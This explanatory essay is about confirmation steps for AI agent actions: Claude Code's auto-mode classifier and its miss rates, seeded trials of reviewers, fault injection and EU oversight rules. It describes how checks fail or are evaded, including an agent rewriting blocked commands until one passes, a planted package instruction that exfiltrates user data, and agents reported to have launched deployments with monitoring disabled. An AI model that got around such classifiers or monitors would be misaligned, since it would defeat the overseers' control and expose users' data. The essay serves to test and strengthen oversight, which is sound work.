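The agency took far longer to correct the alert than to send it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the alert at 8:07 am and the first authoritative correction, on social media, 13 minutes later. A correction went out through the alert system itself 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had not prepared for a false alert.

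Afterwards, the agency suspended drills during its review of the event and introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The FCC told Congress that the agency also worked with its supplier to add more safeguards to the alert software.

The new rule protects only if the second officer forms a view from the original message. An officer who hears a colleague shout that missiles are coming, and is then asked to confirm, knows only what the colleague shouted. The rule also takes time, and a missile from North Korea would reach Hawaii in roughly 20 minutes. It requires two officers at their posts, and both may not be there during a shift change. The rule makes sense for sending alerts, but one person should be able to cancel a false alert, for the same reason that a single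 action should be enough to return a machine to its safe state.

### A classifier as the second checker

Software can also act as a second checker. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a *classifier* (here, a language model that decides whether to block a proposed action) has replaced most permission prompts by default since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading files or editing those inside the project go ahead without review, because reading changes nothing and someone can restore an earlier version of an edited file. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

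| Information | Does the classifier receive it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
| The agent's actions, with the exact commands | Yes | They determine what would happen |
| The agent's explanations | No | A persuasive one could win approval for a bad action |
| What the agent found in files, web pages and command results | No | An attacker may have planted instructions there |

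Withholding the agent's explanations and results from the classifier is meant to make its judgment less dependent on the agent's. If an agent has mistaken a shared folder for its own, its explanation would pass that mistake on to the classifier, as the first nurse's answer does to the second nurse in a double check. Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it was given the explanations and results. It caught the most when given only the actions, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

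Withholding information from the classifier makes some commands harder for it to judge. If the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The classifier also isn't fully independent of the agent, because both are models from the same company and such models tend to share errors.

The classifier first runs a quick filter that flags anything suspicious, and then a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

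In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user, as a second checker, ought to catch these errors, since they know what they meant and could answer in a second.

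### When the decision goes back to a person

The agent normally keeps working after the classifier blocks an action. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the program ends.

These limits matter because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get a command past the classifier, as it would with a human reviewer. The classifier will usually block the same command again, but an agent that rewrites it could find a version that passes.

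When the automated checker blocks a third attempt, the decision passes to a person, who may have stopped reading prompts. The prompt for this decision should therefore look different from the others and list the three blocked attempts with the reasons. A run of blocks is good evidence that something is wrong, and an ordinary prompt doesn't include it.

### How much people added to the classifier

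In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands that people saw. It blocked 937 of them, while people refused 143. In 800 cases only the classifier objected, and in six cases only the person did. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
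| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 137 (14.6%) of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it missed. If the two checks had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. The lower rate on commands that the classifier missed is much as the model of easy and hard cases predicts. Using both checks, with either able to refuse a command, would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

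Six cases are too few to estimate the 5.2% figure precisely. The figure also measures only how much a routine prompt adds to a classifier, so it provides little evidence about a person who takes the time to check one deletion against the payment records.

Putting a classifier before a human reviewer also makes the reviewer's job harder. If one command in 1,000 is wrong and the classifier stops 89% of the wrong ones, about one in 9,000 of the remaining commands is wrong. A reviewer who sees 20 commands a day would then meet a wrong one about every 450 working days, instead of every 50. The wrong commands that the classifier misses will also tend to be hard to spot. If the screen shows that the classifier has already approved a command, automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to agree.

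### The dispute over replacing prompts

Anthropic argues that automated review should replace routine prompts because people have largely stopped reading them. Besides the experiment, it examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

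Outside companies have also tested the classifier, at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% of attempts, on average, had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks had also been developed against an older model.

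The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about planted instructions, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he objects that the classifier replacing these prompts still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results before he believes the company has solved the problem of planted instructions.

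Willison gives an example of an attack that he doubts any classifier could stop. A software package's instructions say to download some model files before running its tests, using a small tool named in the text. The tool sends the user's data to an attacker. The command to run it looks like ordinary test preparation, and nothing in the user's messages or the agent's actions reveals the attack. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, so that it matters less whether a checker, human or automated, spots the bad command.

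Such limits also make the agent less useful, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers describe the classifier as a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns the classifier mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health set the classifier never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these few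 satisfied customers, so their examples show that the combination is practical but not that it is safe.

The online shop example shows why the most dangerous commands still need a person. The agent's command to delete the old orders appears to match the user's request. The classifier would receive both but not the database's contents, so it couldn't detect that the agent had misread a column. It would probably let the deletion through, and so would a second classifier with the same inputs. A person with the payment company's records could catch the mistake.

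For that deletion, the classifier can run first and block the command if it is plainly wrong. Otherwise, the gate should still hold the command for the reviewer and hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

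## Testing whether a confirmation step works

The shop's deletion now has to pass a gate, a screen showing payment records, and a reviewer. Any of these can fail unnoticed for months, because the dangerous commands that would expose the failure are rare. To test them, the shop has to create failures on purpose. It makes sense to test the gate first, then the screen, then the reviewer, since a reviewer's skill makes no difference if the command can run without approval.

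### Injecting faults into the gate

*Fault injection* means breaking something deliberately to see what happens. Testers work on a copy of the system where the hazardous command can do no damage. They cause one fault at a time and check whether the command runs without a valid approval. For the shop's deletion, the faults might include these:

| Fault | The gate passes if |
|---|---|
| The agent's account sends the deletion straight to the database | The database refuses it |
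| The program that shows the prompt crashes | The command keeps waiting |
| The agent changes the year after the reviewer approves | The gate rejects the changed command |
| The agent sends an approved command a second time | Nothing happens |
| The gate restarts between approval and execution | It starts with no approval on record |
| The approval expires a second before the command arrives | The gate asks again |
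| The report of the result never arrives | The gate doesn't retry without a new approval |
| The agent takes control of the reviewer's browser | It still can't approve |

The confirmation step fails the test if a command runs even once without approval. A restart that is harmless before the approval may be dangerous just after it, so testers should repeat each fault at every stage of the sequence. Eight faults at five stages make 40 runs, which a team can automate and repeat after every software change. Testing every pair of these fault-and-stage combinations would take 780 more runs, which is worthwhile mainly for commands that could kill someone.

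NASA expects crewed spacecraft projects to verify its rule on inadvertent operator actions through error analysis, simulation and testing. The flight operations team runs the simulations, and safety staff witness the tests. Any project would be sensible to involve the people who will use the confirmation step, because they know which steps they skip when they hurry.

Fault injection covers only the faults somebody thought of, and an AI agent may find others. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Apollo Research, 2026) that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A team can look for ways around the confirmation step by giving the agent a task it can't finish without the blocked command, again in an isolated copy, and watching what it tries.

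### Tracing each item on the screen

The next test is an audit of independence. The auditor lists every item on the reviewer's screen, follows each one back to its origin, and marks whatever it shares with the computer's recommendation. A planted mistake then shows whether the auditor got it right. In the shop's test copy, the agent again mistakes the customer's registration date for the order date:

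| Item on the screen | Origin | What it shares with the recommendation | With the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The message log | Nothing, if the agent can't edit the log | Looks consistent with the command |
| "41,000 orders" | The gate's trial run | The agent's choice of column | Correct count of the wrong orders |
| The agent's explanation | The agent | Everything | Repeats the mistake |
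| Payments this year for 6,200 of the orders | The payment company | The order numbers used to match the records | Exposes the mistake |

The last row still depends partly on the shop's own database, because a program uses the order numbers stored there to match payments to orders. If those numbers are wrong, the payment company's records may be accurate but appear beside the wrong orders. The auditor should also plant wrong order numbers in the database as part of the test.

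An audit finds shared parts but doesn't measure how much they matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes a *coincident-failure ratio* for this. It compares how often a computer's errors actually get past the checker with how often they would if the two failed independently. In practice this comes down to

ρ = (share of the computer's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted errors that the checker misses)

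A ρ of 1 means that the reviewer is as likely to miss the agent's errors as errors from other sources. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the errors that staff planted but 40% of the agent's own, so that ρ is 4. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 commands, an error gets through once in 2,500 commands, compared with an estimate of once in 10,000 based on the planted errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault and a new measurement whenever either model changes. The ratio is a proposal with little data behind it so far, but it gives testers a good reason to collect the agent's real mistakes and use them in trials.

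### Why the approval rate proves nothing

The approval rate is the easiest figure to get, since every gate can log it. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.9% | 10 |
| Refuses 10 good commands and no dangerous ones | 99.9% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Stops 9 dangerous commands and also refuses 100 good ones | 98.9% | 9 |

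The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, though one is perfect and the other useless.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. This inference is reliable only over many prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 prompts, and so having nothing to override. It takes about 3,000 prompts, or 150 working days at 20 a day, for that chance to fall to 5%.

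Frequent refusals don't show that a confirmation step works either, because people can be wrong when they disagree with a computer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes British and European guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Yet in several parts of the United States, judges have frequently overridden an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

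### Placing false commands among real ones

To measure the catch rate, testers need commands they know are wrong. In a *seeded trial*, they place harmless false commands among the real ones and record what the reviewer does. The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers came from such a trial.

The false commands must be harmless even if the reviewer approves them. The gate can discard them using a marker that neither the reviewer nor the agent can see, and testers should check that it does so before the trial starts. In 1979, test data in NORAD's live warning system caused a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack. The false commands should also arrive at random times and look like real requests.

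Four records are worth keeping:

- *The catch rate* comes from the false commands alone.
- *False refusals* show whether the reviewer is telling good commands from bad or just refusing more. Hossain and colleagues reported both rates for this reason.
- *Decision time* can rule out a proper check. If opening the payment records takes 20 seconds and most approvals take four, nobody is opening them.
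- *Position in the session* shows whether attention is falling.

In an invented trial, a reviewer catches 27 of 30 false commands among the first 20 prompts of each session, but only 18 of 30 after the fiftieth. The reviewer refuses the same share of good commands throughout, while the median decision time falls from 48 seconds to 9. Shorter sessions would probably help this reviewer. If the reviewer had caught 60% from the start and taken 48 seconds per decision, providing better evidence would be more promising than shortening sessions.

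Where software filters the commands before a person sees them, testers should plant false commands in the full stream, before any filtering. If an automated monitor flags 80% of the false commands, a second filter forwards half of those, and the reviewer catches 90% of what arrives, the whole system catches 36%. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this end-to-end measure for AI companies. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

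### How many trials it takes

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching *n* independent false commands in a row is *cⁿ*. For a catch rate of 90%, the chance is 5.2% after 28 commands and 4.7% after 29. So if a reviewer catches all 29, a true rate below 90% would be a poor explanation, because it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the trial supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. In general, a trial without misses needs

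*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*c*)

For 99%, this gives 299. Each miss that the testers allow makes the trial longer:

| Catch rate to support at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and permitted misses in advance. If they instead restart after each miss until the reviewer completes 29 trials in a row without one, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate has a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts. Failing a 29-trial run is also weak evidence of a low catch rate, because a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands has only a 23% chance of finishing without a miss.

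Collecting enough trials in daily work is slow. With 20 prompts a day and one false command in every 100, it takes 145 working days to collect 29 trials and more than six years to collect 299. Ten reviewers together could supply 299 in about 150 days, but the result would describe the group rather than each reviewer. If nine of them caught every false command and the tenth approved them all, the group's average catch rate would still be 90%.

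Trials by the same person, or with the same trick, aren't fully independent either. Hossain and colleagues warn that treating their 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision of their results. Showing one mistake 299 times provides a lot of evidence about that mistake but very little about others.

For a command as rare as the shop's deletion, most trials have to take place in practice sessions. These give testers more control but are less realistic, so a few false commands in live work are a useful check on the results. A dozen false commands are too few to show that a reviewer catches 99% of them.

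### Threat images in airport scanners

Airport security has long used seeded trials. In *threat image projection*, the scanner inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The officer decides whether the bag is safe and then learns whether the threat was a test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports measure officers' detection performance this way. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the US aviation regulator on a checked-baggage scanner that also detected explosives automatically. Its operators therefore worked alongside a computer, much as a reviewer does.

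Real bombs are so rare that without the projected images, an airport would have almost no data on whether its officers could spot one, and the officers would get little feedback. Similarly, US medical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

Airport data also show that a reviewer's performance can decline during a session, which an average over a whole shift would hide. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, notes that performance in tasks with rare targets often declines within the first 30 minutes. One study of projected threat images found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high.

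Judging individual officers is harder. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of threats that represent what officers need to find. It also advises adjusting for each image's difficulty, since a gun seen from the side in an empty bag is much easier to spot than one seen end-on under a laptop. Without this adjustment, a ranking may mostly reflect which officers were shown easier images.

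The images also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer might learn to recognise badly inserted pictures without getting better at recognising bombs. A person confirming commands can likewise recognise a false one by an irrelevant detail, for example if it is the only request without a ticket number.

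A weapon is usually visible in an airport scan, but in most confirmation steps the error in a command may be visible only in another record, such as a payment record. A good result at an airport therefore shows that trained people can find rare targets in front of them, but not that they would look up that other record.

### What seeding does to behaviour

A seeded trial probably makes the reviewer more attentive, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeding partly for this reason. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous and testers add one false command per 100 prompts, the reviewer meets something to refuse about every 90 prompts instead of every 1,000. The measured catch rate therefore applies to review with seeding. Attention may fall again if the trial stops after a month, so for the most dangerous commands it is better to keep seeding for as long as people review them.

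Pistillo and colleagues also warn that detection rates are probably higher in tests than in real use, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers should know that test commands are seeded, since they would otherwise feel tricked, but they should not know when. They may come to treat every strange command as a test, since about ten in eleven would be at the rates above. They should report every refusal in full and learn afterwards which ones were tests.

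### Obvious and subtle errors

Testers tend to plant errors that are easy to invent, such as a command to delete the entire database. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted errors are obvious, the measured catch rate will be 91%. If half of the real errors are subtle, the true rate is about 60%. Running more trials with the same mix of planted errors would make the 91% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

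Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and people may do better or worse than these systems, but it is plausible that people also find a wrong statement easier to notice than a missing one.

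For the shop, the trials should therefore include a deletion with the right date but the wrong column, and a screen that leaves out the 1,900 orders without payment records. Some trials should show a false summary beside correct evidence, a test that Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next step for their own approval screen. Testers should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and they need 29 trials of each kind without a miss before they can claim a 90% catch rate.

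### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't set a catch rate. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that tidies a shop's database would probably not qualify.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance, a checklist and an empirical trial. Applied to the five abilities, the two might look like this:

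| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist might accept | What a trial could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | A training certificate | The catch rate for the system's typical errors |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A briefing on the subject | Accuracy when the system's advice is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A manual | Whether the person can say what a command would do |
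| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A "refuse" button | Whether a refusal actually stops the command |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop button | The time until the system is in a safe state |

The last row can matter a lot. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A checklist would have recorded that there was a monitor, a reviewer and a means of stopping the run, but not how long the run continued after it was flagged.

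Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm. "Separately" suggests that the two checks are independent, but they may not be, because both people could be looking at the same blurred photograph.

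None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

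Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Langer and colleagues see drawbacks in using either checklists or trials to check compliance. Checklists take little effort, but oversight that doesn't work may pass them, and without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Trials need specialists and time, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and some errors, such as an unfair decision, have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a trial where the checklist leaves doubt. A confirmation step is easier to test in a trial than most of their cases, because the gate already records every decision and the testers know which commands are false.

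### The case against oversight rules

Green makes a more basic objection, that people can't do what such rules expect. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

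Green argues that oversight rules do harm because they let an agency adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior employee rather than the managers who chose the system. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and the evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

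One reply is that these rules were never meant to be the only safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), from a research seminar on human oversight, treats oversight as one safety layer among several. How well it catches errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether the available interventions work. Organisations must design for these conditions and evaluate whether they are met.

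*Builder, Defender, Breaker* accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a narrower conclusion. It argues that people become less independent of a machine as they are exposed to it, and that their independence needs protection, for instance by having them judge before they see the machine's answer. An operator who lacks the competence, information or time to review shouldn't count as oversight. People would still decide the system's purpose, answer for the results and keep the power to stop it, none of which involves approving individual actions.

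Green's evidence is strongest for decisions like pretrial release, where nobody can look up the right answer. A judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the shop's reviewer can check whether a customer paid last month. The objection is therefore weaker for a confirmation step with an independent source, and close to decisive for one without. The replies don't refute Green's main demand, because they also require evidence that oversight works. An organisation that has never measured its reviewer's catch rate has no good basis for citing the reviewer as evidence that its system is safe.

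### Time, authority and protection

Reviewers can pass a trial and still fail at work if their employer makes careful checking impossible. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Organisations that use high-risk systems are also legally required, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

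If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can do at most 12 an hour. When 30 commands arrive each hour, most won't be properly checked unless the employer adds reviewers, reduces the number of prompts or lets commands wait. The employer can detect this problem before it causes an accident by comparing the length of the queue with the median decision time.

To test whether a reviewer has the authority to make a refusal hold, testers can place a false command just before a deadline, when refusing is most inconvenient, and see whether a manager overrules the reviewer or asks a more obliging colleague to approve the command. If someone senior may overrule a refusal, that person should have to look at the same evidence and record the decision under their own name.

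The employer also has to accept refusals that turn out to be unnecessary. A refusal is reasonable if the evidence on the screen at the time gave grounds for doubt, even if the command was correct. If a reviewer holds a deletion for an hour because the payment records are missing, the employer should record the delay and find out why the records were missing, but shouldn't count the refusal against the reviewer.
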